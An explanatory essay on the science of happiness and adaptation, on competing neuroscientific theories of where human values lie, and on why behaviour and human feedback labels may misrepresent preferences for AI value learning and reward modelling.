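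The evidence for a link to dopamine is also incomplete. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives signals from dopamine neurons, varied with the same three quantities and predicted later happiness ratings. But a test of whether rewards affected happiness through this activity was not significant. More direct evidence comes from a drug study, in which raising people's dopamine levels made small rewards produce about as much happiness as large ones.

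### Winning, learning and the wording of the question

Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, designed a task in which the size of a prize was unrelated to what people needed to learn. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won, which varied at random, but people had to learn each car's chance of winning from the results. In a stable version, one car won 80 per cent of the time. In a volatile version, the better car changed every 20 races.

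Suppose someone thinks a car has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If it wins, their probability error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. Their reward prediction error depends on the prize, and is 10 − 8 = 2 points for a prize of 10 and 50 − 40 = 10 points for a prize of 50. Happiness followed the probability error more closely. A model with estimated probabilities and probability errors explained 58 per cent of the variation in happiness in the stable version and 62 per cent in the volatile one, compared with 43 and 48 per cent for a model with expected points and reward prediction errors.

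People did care about the points when they chose. When the car less likely to win had the higher average payoff, they picked it 61 per cent of the time in the stable version and 76 per cent in the volatile one. An observer who inferred what they wanted from their happiness ratings would have wrongly concluded that the number of points did not matter to them.

It is less clear that learning caused the happiness, because people may just have enjoyed picking the winner. A model that only counted recent wins and losses fitted the ratings about as well, and slightly better in the volatile version. People also learned about three times as fast from each race in that version, but their happiness still depended on about the same number of past races.

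How much feelings depend on expectations also varies with how researchers measure them. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026), 101 people chose between pairs of images that won or lost them money, and saw what both images would have paid. When people rated their general mood, prediction errors accounted for about 50 per cent of the measured effects, comparisons with the other image for 24 per cent, and the reward itself for 18 per cent. In a second study, 191 people rated how a particular image or outcome made them feel. The reward accounted for 71 per cent, comparisons for 9 per cent and prediction errors for 4 per cent. The two studies also used different prizes and odds, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole difference. Still, a researcher with only the first result would think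 that feelings were mostly relative, when the second suggests that they depend mostly on the reward itself.

Mood can affect later judgements too. In an experiment described in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set that paid about as well as the first. Among people with less stable emotions, those who had won on the wheel later preferred the second set, and those who had lost preferred the first. Eldar and colleagues think this bias usually helps learning. If fruit becomes more plentiful on every tree at once, an animal that finds more than it expected on several trees gets into a better mood. The next fruit then seems better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations of the remaining trees faster. But the same bias is a source of error for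 an AI system trying to learn which slot machine someone prefers.

### Agents that are never satisfied

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to study why expectations and comparisons might be useful. Their agents explored a small grid in search of food, which gave a reward of 1. Most other squares gave 0. The agents learned from a modified reward:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

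Here r is the ordinary reward, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of its action, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets. With the second term, the agent gets less for a reward it expects. The third term compares every reward with a fixed standard.

In a 7 × 7 grid where an agent could stay at the food once it got there, agents that learned only from r collected an average of 1,322 units of food reward in 2,500 steps, while agents that learned only from the comparison with ρ collected 2,097. With the aspiration ρ set to 0.9, every visit to an empty square gave the second group −0.9, so they soon preferred squares they had not tried. For the agents that learned only from r, new and old empty squares were equally unrewarding, so they found the food mostly by chance.

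The advantage grew when the food moved occasionally. Over 5,000 steps, ordinary agents collected 840 units, agents with only an aspiration level 2,669, and agents with both expectations and aspirations 2,846. With a discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary agent that stays at the food eventually values that square at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When the food disappears, the agent needs many unrewarded steps to bring this value down. With an aspiration of 0.95, the square is worth only 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, so the agent leaves much sooner.

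If we treat f as an agent's happiness, as Dubey and colleagues do for illustration, the agents that collected the most food were often fairly unhappy. Lower aspirations made agents happier but worse at finding food, and aspirations that were too high reduced both happiness and performance. In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent agents somewhere else, some agents with only an aspiration level began taking long detours around the food. They had visited the empty squares so often that they had learned to avoid being sent back there.

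The result depends on how the agents explored. They tried actions at random, and a better method could provide some of the same benefit. Dubey and colleagues also searched for the best aspiration level for each environment, and evolution or a person's upbringing might not produce that level. Even so, the simulations show that relative feelings can serve an absolute aim, in this case the designer's aim of getting as much food as possible. Subtracting a fixed ρ at every step lowers the total for every plan by the same amount, so a fully informed agent would rank its plans as before. A machine that watched one of these agents and tried to keep the agent's f high could do so by lowering the agent's aspirations, and the agent would then find less food.

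### Lottery winners, accidents and life events

The *hedonic treadmill* is the idea that happiness always returns to its old level. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell gave it that name in 1971. The best-known evidence for it comes from a 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, who compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a comparison group of 22 people. On a scale from 0 to 5, the lottery winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

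The accident victims in this study were significantly less happy than the comparison group, although they were above the midpoint of the scale and less unhappy than one might have expected. As Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, this is nearly the reverse of the complete recovery that people often cite the study to prove. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, but a sample of 22 could easily miss a moderate effect. The study measured each person only once, so it could not show whether anyone's happiness changed.

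Larger studies of lottery winners have found different results. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Because chance determined who won, this is strong evidence that money can raise life satisfaction for a long time.

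Studies that follow the same people through other events find that adaptation varies:

- **Marriage.** In German data, Richard Lucas and colleagues found a small rise in life satisfaction around the wedding that on average disappeared within a few years. This looks like complete adaptation. But Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, cite later work that found a lasting change. The two can be consistent if married people return to their earlier level while similar people who stay single become less satisfied.
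- **Unemployment.** Losing a job lowers satisfaction sharply, and Lucas and colleagues found that people did not fully recover even after they found another one.
- **Disability.** In a 2007 study of German and British data, Lucas found drops of between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, with little recovery. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated from British data that people recover about 30 per cent of the loss after a severe disability and about 50 per cent after a moderate one.

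A fading effect can also have several causes. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, argue that psychologists have relied too much on an analogy with the senses, as if people got used to unemployment the way their eyes get used to the dark. Someone who lives beside a busy road might stop hearing the traffic, still hear it but no longer mind, or move their bed to the back of the house. Their satisfaction could recover equally in all three cases, but the person who moved the bed still wants less noise and has found a way to get it.

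### Income and the shape of happiness

Studies of income test more directly whether happiness has a ceiling. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that the everyday happiness of Americans stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed Killingsworth's data in *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023). Happiness levelled off at around $100,000 only for roughly the least happy fifth of people. For most others it rose steadily with the logarithm of income, and for the happiest group it rose faster still.

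A logarithmic curve has no ceiling. Each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The original plateau arose partly because Kahneman and Deaton used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Once most people in an income group answer yes to questions about happiness, the answers cannot show that a richer group is happier still.

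These studies compare people with different incomes at the same time, but comparisons over time often give quite different results. Between 1959 and 2008, income per person in the United States nearly tripled, while Americans' reported life satisfaction showed no clear trend. The economist Richard Easterlin attributed this contrast, known as the Easterlin paradox, to rising aspirations and to people comparing themselves with others who are also getting richer. There is some evidence that such comparisons affect happiness even over minutes. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) found that people's momentary happiness depended on their partner's rewards as well as their own. But Dignum and colleagues also cite studies in which income and well-being rise together over time, so the paradox remains in dispute.

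### Whether feelings or scales have changed

Suppose a woman rates her life satisfaction at 7 out of 10 in 2015 and again in 2025, after her income has doubled. She may be no more satisfied than before. Alternatively, she may be much more satisfied but have raised her idea of what a 10 would be. Prati and Senik express the difference in two formulas:

Hedonic treadmill: reported satisfaction = f(h(c, a))

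Rescaling: reported satisfaction = f(h(c), a)

Here c stands for her circumstances, a for her aspirations, h for how satisfied she feels, and f for how she turns that feeling into a number. On the treadmill, higher aspirations make her feel less satisfied, whereas under rescaling they change only the number she reports. Either process can produce a 7 in each year.

To recover the feeling, Prati and Senik assume that

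reported satisfaction = (h − k) / d

where k measures how far the whole scale has moved up and d how far it has stretched. With k = 0 and d = 1.1, a feeling that once scored 8 now scores 7.3. With k = 2 and d = 1, it scores 6.

Prati and Senik estimate these changes by asking people how satisfied they used to be. In 1959 Americans placed themselves at an average of 6.58 on a ladder from the worst possible life (0) to the best (10). In 1964 another sample averaged 6.81 but placed their lives five years earlier at 5.92. Some of the gap between 6.58 and 5.92 could be faulty memory. In a separate test, people recalled their satisfaction two weeks earlier as 0.12 points lower than they had reported at the time. Two weeks is too short for much rescaling, so Prati and Senik treat the 0.12 as memory error and raise the 5.92 to 6.04.

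On this account, a level of satisfaction that people rated 6.58 in 1959 was rated only 6.04 in 1964. If the scale stretched while its bottom stayed fixed, each step in 1964 covered 6.58/6.04 = 1.09 times as much satisfaction as in 1959, and the 1964 average of 6.81 was equivalent to 7.42 on the old scale. If the whole scale moved up instead, the 1964 average was equivalent to 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35. Repeating the calculation every five years up to 2008 gives an average of 17.2 on the 1959 scale if the scale stretched, which is about two and a half times the starting level. If the scale moved up, the result is about twice the starting level.

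Prati and Senik do not believe that Americans became more than twice as satisfied. Their calculation attributes the whole gap, apart from the memory error, to rescaling and none of it to adaptation. They think both processes occur and the true trend lies between the corrected line and the flat one.

The main objection is that people may infer a past feeling rather than remember it. The woman in the example might say in 2025 that her life in 2015 was a 5 because she remembers feeling less satisfied, or because she remembers her small flat and old car and infers that she must have been less satisfied. Easterlin thought that people made this inference, judging their past circumstances by their present aspirations. If so, the gap between her two ratings for 2015 would not be evidence of rescaling. Prati and Senik tested their assumption that memory error stays constant over longer periods, but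 they used people's recall of their income, which is easier to check than a feeling and may be easier to remember.

The method gives plausible results for some bad periods. Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. When the figures are corrected for a stretching or shrinking scale, their satisfaction fell by almost two points between those years. In France and Germany, reported satisfaction did not fall in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but corrected satisfaction did.

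Its results for individual life events are more mixed. Prati and Senik used German data from the 1980s to estimate the change in satisfaction over the year in which each event took place:

| Event | Reported change | Corrected, if the scale stretches | Corrected, if the scale moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Birth of a child | −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Losing a job | −0.84 | −0.50 | −0.74 |
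| Leaving unemployment | 0.92 | 1.92 | 1.04 |
| Death of a spouse | −0.60 | −0.04 | −0.80 |

The correction makes having a child look good for parents, or at least not bad, which may help explain why people have children. But the stretching version implies that the death of a spouse has almost no effect on satisfaction in the first year. That is hard to believe, although the data included only 70 such deaths.

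The corrected figures agree better with people's own view of whether their lives have improved. Among 990 people in Britain, the correlation was 0.53 or 0.60, depending on the version, compared with 0.34 for the change in reported satisfaction. This is weak support, because if the scale only shifts, the corrected change is essentially today's rating of life now minus today's rating of life last year, which should agree with another comparison made on the same day. The corrected figures also predicted better who would marry or have a child in the following year, which is stronger support.

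Harrison's *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* tests rescaling without relying on memory. If each point on a scale comes to cover more feeling, the same event should move people fewer points. In about 650,000 German survey responses from 1991 to 2022, the average effect of five major life events fell by about 35 per cent. That would fit a scale on which a point covered about 1.5 times as much feeling in 2022 as in 1991, but the events could also have come to matter less, for example because people had more help coping with them.

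There is a good case that some adaptation is real. Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer, whose work Prati and Senik discuss, also compared past ratings with people's memories of them and concluded that rescaling could not fully explain how satisfaction changes after major events. Many Americans also do not think they rescale. When Prati and Senik asked about the past five years, 30 per cent saw no change at either end of the scale, while 42 per cent said their idea of the best possible life had risen and 20 per cent said it had fallen.

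Rescaling, in which people change their standard for a 10, makes lasting effects easier to interpret than fading ones. Raising the standard tends to hide an improvement, and lowering it tends to hide a loss. So if Swedish lottery winners still report more satisfaction after a decade, or disabled people still report less, the real difference is probably at least as large as the reported one. If the reported difference disappears, we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the feeling faded or the standard changed.

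### Getting used to a loss and still wanting it reversed

Even a perfect measure of feelings would measure only experienced utility, which is how good an outcome feels. This often differs from decision utility, the weight the outcome gets in a choice. Prati and Senik cite a 2012 study by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues in which the goal of maximising happiness explained people's choices in only about 80 per cent of cases.

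Feelings do influence choices. In a third experiment by Parr and colleagues, 421 people chose between images that gained or lost them 5 cents, or paid nothing. Before each choice, they saw a separate gain or loss of up to $2, which had a 50% chance of replacing the image's payment whichever image they chose. They felt worse about the image's payment when they had missed a $2 win than when they had avoided a $2 loss. They later tended to choose images that had happened to come with better feelings. But they also preferred images that had paid more, even after accounting for how those payments had made them feel. This second preference fits poorly with a strong version of Gershman's proposal that people pursue prediction errors themselves. So does the finding that people betting on cars cared about prizes that had little effect on their happiness.

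The two kinds of utility can differ most after a lasting loss. Suppose a cook loses her sense of smell after an infection. Her life satisfaction drops from 8 to 5, then returns to 8 over three years through real adaptation, with no rescaling. When a surgeon then offers an operation to restore her sense of smell, she accepts at once, even though it costs £20,000 and takes two painful months to recover from.

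A machine that tried to maximise her satisfaction would advise against the operation, because her satisfaction is already back at 8 and the operation would bring two bad months and a large bill. People sometimes learn to want less after hardship, but although her feelings have adapted, she still wants to taste her own cooking, notice when the milk has gone off and smell the sea again.

She could still be making a mistake. If she wants the operation only because she expects to be much happier afterwards, evidence that other patients soon return to their old level of satisfaction is a good reason for her to reconsider. The machine could show her that evidence and ask again. If she still wants the operation, her recovered satisfaction is no reason to doubt that she means it.

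## Which quantity in the brain, if any, is a person's values

The cook's satisfaction recovered after she lost her sense of smell, but she still wanted the operation. Anyone who infers the structure of human values from brain signals has to say what in her brain that wish depends on. The main candidates are the innate reward function, the learned estimate of value, one of several systems that contribute to choice, and the concepts and drives a person acquires over a lifetime. These can differ in shape, since satiety limits the reward from water but not the wish to save more lives.

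Heroin would strongly activate most people's reward systems, yet most people who have never taken it do not want it. An account of where values are in the brain should explain why.

### The innate reward function

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers whether AI systems should learn people's reward functions. A person's reward function is their innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. People are typically born disposed to treat food, sex and some social contact as good, and injury and illness as bad, but they have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. The reward function is fundamental in one sense, because a person's other values come from it and from their circumstances.

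Butlin tests this measure by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Such a life would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement. But some researchers think progress in learning is itself rewarding, and if so, a high-reward life would include learning too.

Heroin is a problem for this view. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward signal comes from outside the learner. But an animal generates its own reward signals from what it sees and tastes, so Andrew Barto has argued that the learner is only part of the animal's mind. Butlin points out that a life of direct brain stimulation could then be full of reward. A life on heroin presumably could be too, and few people would call either a good life. A defender could reply that only real food and real friends count as rewards,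 and that the drug imitates their effects. But the signal is the same in both cases, so the defender needs some other reason to call one cause genuine and the other an imitation.

If the reward function were a person's values, the limits that satiety places on thirst and hunger would apply directly to those values. Butlin doubts that people have a single reward function, because the brain seems to learn values in several ways that may use different reward functions.

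### Learned value

Many reinforcement learning systems have an *actor*, which selects actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of the situations they lead to. Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes that human preferences are largely the estimates of a critic in the brain. On this theory, a person who values freedom has learned to give a high estimate to plans that would bring it. Herd acknowledges that most of the precise evidence comes from animals predicting simple rewards a few seconds ahead, and that extending it to abstract ideas is an extrapolation.

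A commenter objected that a person's reward circuitry, separated from the rest of the brain, would still respond strongly to heroin. The commenter argued that the aversion to heroin is stored in the actor, as a result of everything the person has lived through, so the critic alone lacks information about what the person values. Herd replied that the critic also evaluates the consequences a person foresees. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 50 to the rush and −300 to a life of addiction, and the person thinks addiction is 40 per cent likely. The total is 50 − 0.4 × 300 = −70, so the person refuses. Someone who never thought about addiction would have only the 50 and might accept.

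Distinguishing reward from value removes part of this disagreement. Heroin would give a large reward to someone who has never taken it, but that person's estimate of its value can still be low. A few doses would probably raise the estimate. If the estimate is what the person values, the drug has then made them value heroin more, and a machine could satisfy their values by supplying more of it. Most people who refuse heroin would see this change as another reason to refuse.

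*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes that people form concepts that group together situations in which they have received rewards, and come to value those situations for their own sake. In this account, the good or bad feeling attached to each concept encodes at least part of the brain's value function. The feeling can spread. For example, someone afraid of snakes may avoid the zoo and later become anxious about any occasion where a friend might suggest going there. A reinforcement learner similarly spreads value from a situation to those that tend to come before it.

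In Sotala's framework, a person might refuse even harmless heroin because the idea of being a drug user feels bad. In Herd's account, if chemists removed all risk of addiction, the sum would be 50 and the person should accept, unless the critic also gave a low value to being a drug user. Sotala admits that the framework does not fully explain why people act against desires of this kind. Sotala also bases values mainly on liking rather than wanting, because wanting without liking intuitively seems closer to compulsion. That is a judgement about which feelings should count, and Sotala presents it as provisional.

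Value estimates also mix ends with means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. A critic combines the two by design, since it gives a banknote a high estimate because of what the banknote can buy. A machine that treated that estimate as a person's final goal might keep collecting banknotes after shops stopped accepting them.

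One finding about relative coding is that if an animal has recently received up to ten food pellets, four pellets produce only about 4/10 of the dopamine response they would produce if four had been the most it had received. Herd suggests from this that humans do not maximise any single quantity, and that their effective utility function depends on their past. This follows only if the brain uses the rescaled signal to choose, without correcting for the scale. Monkeys choosing between juices corrected for it, but people comparing symbols from memory often did not, so Herd's conclusion may be right for some choices and wrong for others.

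### Several systems for valuing things

In one influential theory, the brain learns and chooses using three systems. A *model-based* system predicts each action's outcomes and evaluates them according to current needs. A *model-free* system stores a value for each action and reuses it. A *Pavlovian* system makes animals approach or withdraw from certain things automatically.

Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for cheese, then finds out that the cheese is poisoned. The model-based system would stop pressing at once. The model-free system has stored only the value of pressing, not what the lever delivers, so it would keep pressing until experience lowered that value. The Pavlovian system can be even less flexible. In an experiment Hershberger reported in 1986, food moved away when animals approached it and came closer when they retreated, but the animals could not stop approaching.

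Some writers have hoped to find a consistent set of human preferences in the model-based system, which are hard to see in behaviour because the other two systems also influence it. On this view, a heroin user who injects while wishing to stop is acting on stored values and automatic responses to the sight of the needle, even though the model-based system predicts a bad outcome. Someone who has never used the drug has no such habit and can act on that prediction.

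This describes many conflicts within a person well. But the model-based system needs to know how good each outcome is before it can compare plans, so its ability to plan does not show whether the rush is worth having. Nobody has established whether it uses a consistent utility function or how the brain combines the three systems. People might also want to keep some of what the other two systems contribute, which could include much of love and friendship.

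### Concepts and contextual drives

*Shard theory* holds that a person's values are a collection of learned drives, each most active in situations like those in which it formed. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the reasoning behind this view. If engineers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, the reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it in the bin. The robot may then seek out rubbish without caring about the reward signal. Similarly, a child whose parents praise honesty might grow into an adult who cares about honesty but no longer about the praise.

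According to shard theory, reward strengthens only what a person has done, so someone who has never taken heroin has no drive to seek it, however large the reward would be. Some supporters add that existing drives steer people away from anything that would replace those drives. A simpler explanation is that people can foresee heroin destroying things they care about, such as their work and friendships.

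A related view gives culture a larger role. People learn concepts such as fairness or loyalty mostly from language and the people around them, and innate rewards are only loosely attached to these concepts. A teenager can therefore learn from a film that heroin ruins lives, and reject the drug without ever trying it. The view can also explain why a prisoner might go on hunger strike, even though hunger is one of the strongest innate signals.

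If values are concepts, their shape depends more on what the concepts mean than on how neurons fire. A person can have some wishes that can be completely fulfilled and others that always leave room for more, and these wishes can conflict. If the person has no settled way to trade them off, no single utility function describes their preferences, so there is no such function that could have a ceiling.

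In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that the way people divide up their options can contain part of their values. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still starts planning lunch by asking herself, "meat or dairy?" Someone who asked "spicy or mild?" might end up with a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and that part of her still values her former way of life.

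A critic could say that Masha has merely kept an old habit of thought. Aronowitz replies that such divisions have understandable causes, influence what people do, and do not follow from their current rewards. This seems to make them relevant to a machine that predicts Masha's choices, but it is less clear that the machine should help her preserve them. The idea does fit heroin well. Most people never consider using it when they decide how to spend an evening, so a search of their brains for a calculation that rejects it might find nothing.

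### Reward as evidence

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell start from the fact that people can be wrong about their values. Someone might say, "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I was just doing what my family expected." Wentworth and Lorell propose that people have beliefs about their own values, and that reward signals are evidence for those beliefs.

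Their example is a person eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. The taste is pleasant, so the diner concludes that escamoles are good. Then the diner learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. But the diner recognises that people feel disgust at almost any insect in their mouths, so the disgust is weak evidence about the diner's values, and the diner partly returns to the first opinion.

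Suppose the diner starts 20 per cent confident that eating escamoles goes against their values, and would certainly feel disgust if it did. If they would otherwise feel disgust only 10 per cent of the time, then by Bayes' rule feeling it raises their confidence to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71 per cent. If they would otherwise feel it 90 per cent of the time, their confidence rises only to 22 per cent.

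By the same reasoning, if heroin produces a rush in everyone, whatever they value, the rush is no evidence of what any of them values. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare the rush to a television screen that suddenly turns half blue. A viewer would conclude that the television was faulty, not that half of the object on the screen had become a blue square.

On this view, a person's values need not share the properties of the reward signal. A grocer can weigh potatoes on a balance by adding known weights to the other pan until the two are level. The pointer can move only so far, its position depends on what is in the other pan, and it returns to zero when the pans balance, but none of this is true of the potatoes' weight. Similarly, a person could learn about values that are neither bounded nor relative from a bounded signal that reflects only the difference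 from what they expected.

A person's values could still be bounded for reasons other than the maximum firing rate of neurons. Wentworth and Lorell think that a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values gives a compact explanation of the person's reward signals. When an animal short of salt comes to want a taste it used to avoid, an observer could say that its values have changed, or that it has always valued having the right amount of salt in its body. The second explanation is simpler, and the value it describes has a set point. This conclusion comes from the pattern of rewards over time and does not depend on how fast the animal's neurons can fire.

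The main difficulty is deciding which signals to explain away. One commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* pointed out that some people say they love a drug and do not regard the rush as interference. The commenter thought this depends on whether the idea of themselves pursuing the drug seems good or bad to them. Similarly, someone who has taken an allergy pill may at first blame it for their tiredness, but later decide that work can wait and that they want to go to bed. If the commenter is right, a person who dismisses the rush as a false signal may be expressing an attitude to the drug, and the Bayes' rule calculation only makes that attitude look like a discovery.

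### Whether brain data can refute a model of choice

Economists have had their own dispute about what brain signals can show. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay that other economists were already discussing in 2006, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue against using neuroscience to test economic theories. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, restate the case as two arguments:

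- Economic models are meant to explain only choices. They say nothing about the brain, so brain data can neither confirm nor refute them.
- Two models either predict different choices or the same ones. If the predictions differ, economists can test them by observing choices. If they do not, economists have no interest in telling the models apart.

The first argument applies directly to bounded utility, which is a claim about choices between gambles. A recording of a saturated neuron cannot confirm or refute that claim without a theory of how the neuron affects choice.

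Caplin and Dean consider both arguments a fair challenge, and answer that economists should build models that include the new data. Suppose a shopper buys marmalade instead of jam on Monday and jam instead of marmalade on Tuesday. Her tastes may have changed, or she may not have noticed the marmalade on Tuesday. If nobody can see how she searches the shelves, a model in which she always takes the best thing she has noticed can explain any purchases.

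Caplin and Dean propose making this model testable by letting people highlight the option they currently like best and change it as often as they want. The experimenter counts whichever option is highlighted at a random moment, so people have a reason to keep their choice up to date. If the shopper switches from jam to marmalade, she must have known about the jam and preferred the marmalade. If she also switches from marmalade to jam, the model is wrong. A version of the model with fixed preferences can reproduce several apparent inconsistencies, including a bias towards the status quo.

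Caplin and Dean treat dopamine in the same way. If it signals prediction error, a better prize from the same lottery should produce a larger response, and the same prize from a better lottery should produce a smaller one. All fully expected prizes should produce the same response. Experimenters can check these conditions without assuming how much anyone values a prize. Caplin and Dean describe dopamine as an input to the construction of utility, so there could be other inputs even if dopamine meets the conditions.

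Others think Gul and Pesendorfer draw the line between economics and neuroscience in the wrong place. In *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, Glenn Harrison and Don Ross defend research that applies economic models to brain cells, and object that its critics arbitrarily dismiss some facts about how people process information. According to a 2006 Econlib commentary, Gul and Pesendorfer are right that neuroscience cannot contradict basic economics, but it can fill in details, such as whether people value money directly or only for what it buys.

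An AI system that helps people has more reason than an economist to care about what causes their choices. If the shopper missed the marmalade on Tuesday, an assistant that shops for her should buy marmalade every time, but if her tastes changed, it should have bought jam that day. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the assistant only has to point out the marmalade and observe another choice. That would work here, but some mistakes would persist however many choices the assistant observed.

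### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe everything a person would do, in every possible situation, as a policy π. To explain the policy, an observer needs a reward function R, which here stands for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any mistakes:

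p(R) = π

Many different pairs of p and R give exactly the same policy. Sotala gives the example of a game in which a child can point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and gets the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. They would do this if they wanted more treats but could not stop themselves from pointing at them, which is how most adults would explain it. They would also do this if they wanted fewer treats and planned perfectly, or if they did not care about treats and enjoyed pointing at the fuller tray.

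Watching the children in other games might rule out some wrong explanations, but never all of them. For any policy, an observer can define a reward function R that gives 1 point for doing what the policy specifies and 0 for anything else. A perfectly rational planner with this R will follow the policy in every situation. So will a planner that always chooses the worst action, if the observer flips the sign of R. A third planner could follow the policy even if R were 0 for every action.

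Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, gives no reason to choose the correct pair and may favour the artificial ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces p and R. If the shortest program for the child's policy is a million bits long, the artificial pairs need only slightly more, because they consist of the policy and a few extra instructions. The correct pair cannot be much shorter, because running its planner produces the policy. It will probably be longer, since it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

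The result is compatible with people knowing what others want, but they need assumptions that the behaviour itself does not supply. For example, an adult who sees a child cry after getting two treats assumes that crying is a sign of disappointment. Machine learning researchers often assume that people approximately maximise expected utility. In the game with the treats, a machine that made this assumption would take each wrong answer as further evidence that the child wanted fewer treats. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges both the expected utility assumption and the assumption that preferences adequately represent people's values.

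### What neuroscience can contribute

The best argument for using neuroscience is that it provides evidence that behaviour doesn't. The artificial pairs all predict the same actions, but they may predict different brain activity. If recordings showed that one part of the child's brain ranked five treats above two, and that another part failed to stop the hand from pointing, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that the child plans perfectly and wants fewer treats.

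To reach that conclusion, a researcher has to treat the first part as the child's wants and the second as a source of error. This assumption is easy to accept because the child would probably agree with it, but other cases are harder. Suppose recordings from a heroin user show a stored habit overriding a model-based prediction that another dose will make things worse. Suppose the same pattern appears in a tired father who gets up when his baby cries, although his model-based system predicts that he would be better off asleep. Many people would call the user's habit an error and the father's habit an expression of love. The recordings show how the habit produced the action in both cases, but people judge the two habits differently because of their views about what each man would endorse.

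Once people have said which of their choices or wants to ignore, brain data can help a machine identify them. A shopper might ask an assistant to ignore any choice she made without noticing the alternatives, and a record of her eye movements could identify those choices. A heroin user might ask it to disregard whatever he wants during a craving, and a brain signal that reliably accompanied craving could show when to do so. Evidence of rescaling in the brains of Bavard and colleagues' subjects would help explain a choice that was a mistake by their own standard. But a similar signal in the brain of a runner who wants to beat the others would be no reason to ignore the wish to win.

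## How human feedback departs from the standard model

Engineers who train AI systems almost always have only people's labels to work from, without recordings of the labellers' brains. If labellers judge each response relative to others they have seen, as Bavard and colleagues' subjects judged symbols, the reward model may pick up some of that relativity, with the amount depending on the kind of label.

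### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose each response has a worth r on the single fixed scale that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but the labeller feels

(r − m) / s

The reference m might be the typical quality of the responses the labeller has seen that day, and the scale s might be how widely they varied. When the labeller compares A and B in one context, m and s are the same for both, so the felt difference is

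(r(A) − m)/s − (r(B) − m)/s = (r(A) − r(B))/s

The reference cancels when a labeller compares two responses, so someone who has spent the morning reading excellent responses will make the same choices as someone who has spent it reading bad ones, as long as they have the same s. People can therefore get completely used to a general level of quality without distorting the comparisons.

The scale s does not cancel, because it divides the difference in value between the two responses. Suppose A is worth 2 more than B. In a batch of widely varying responses, where s is 4, the felt difference is 0.5 and the labeller prefers A 62 per cent of the time. In a batch of similar responses, where s is 1, the felt difference is 2 and the labeller prefers A 88 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes s is always 1 will infer a gap of 0.5 from the first batch and 2 from the second. When engineers then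 train the language model with a penalty weight of 1, using the first estimate multiplies A's odds against B by 1.6, and using the second multiplies them by 7.4.

The error changes only the size of the gaps within one batch, but it can reverse a trade-off across batches. Suppose labellers judge accuracy in a batch where s is 4 and politeness in a batch where s is 1. Accuracy is worth 4 to them and politeness 2, but the learner infers 1 for accuracy and 2 for politeness. The learner will score a polite, inaccurate answer above a rude, accurate one, although the labellers would usually choose the accurate one. Asking them to compare those two answers directly would expose the mistake, so it helps to include comparisons that set one quality against another.

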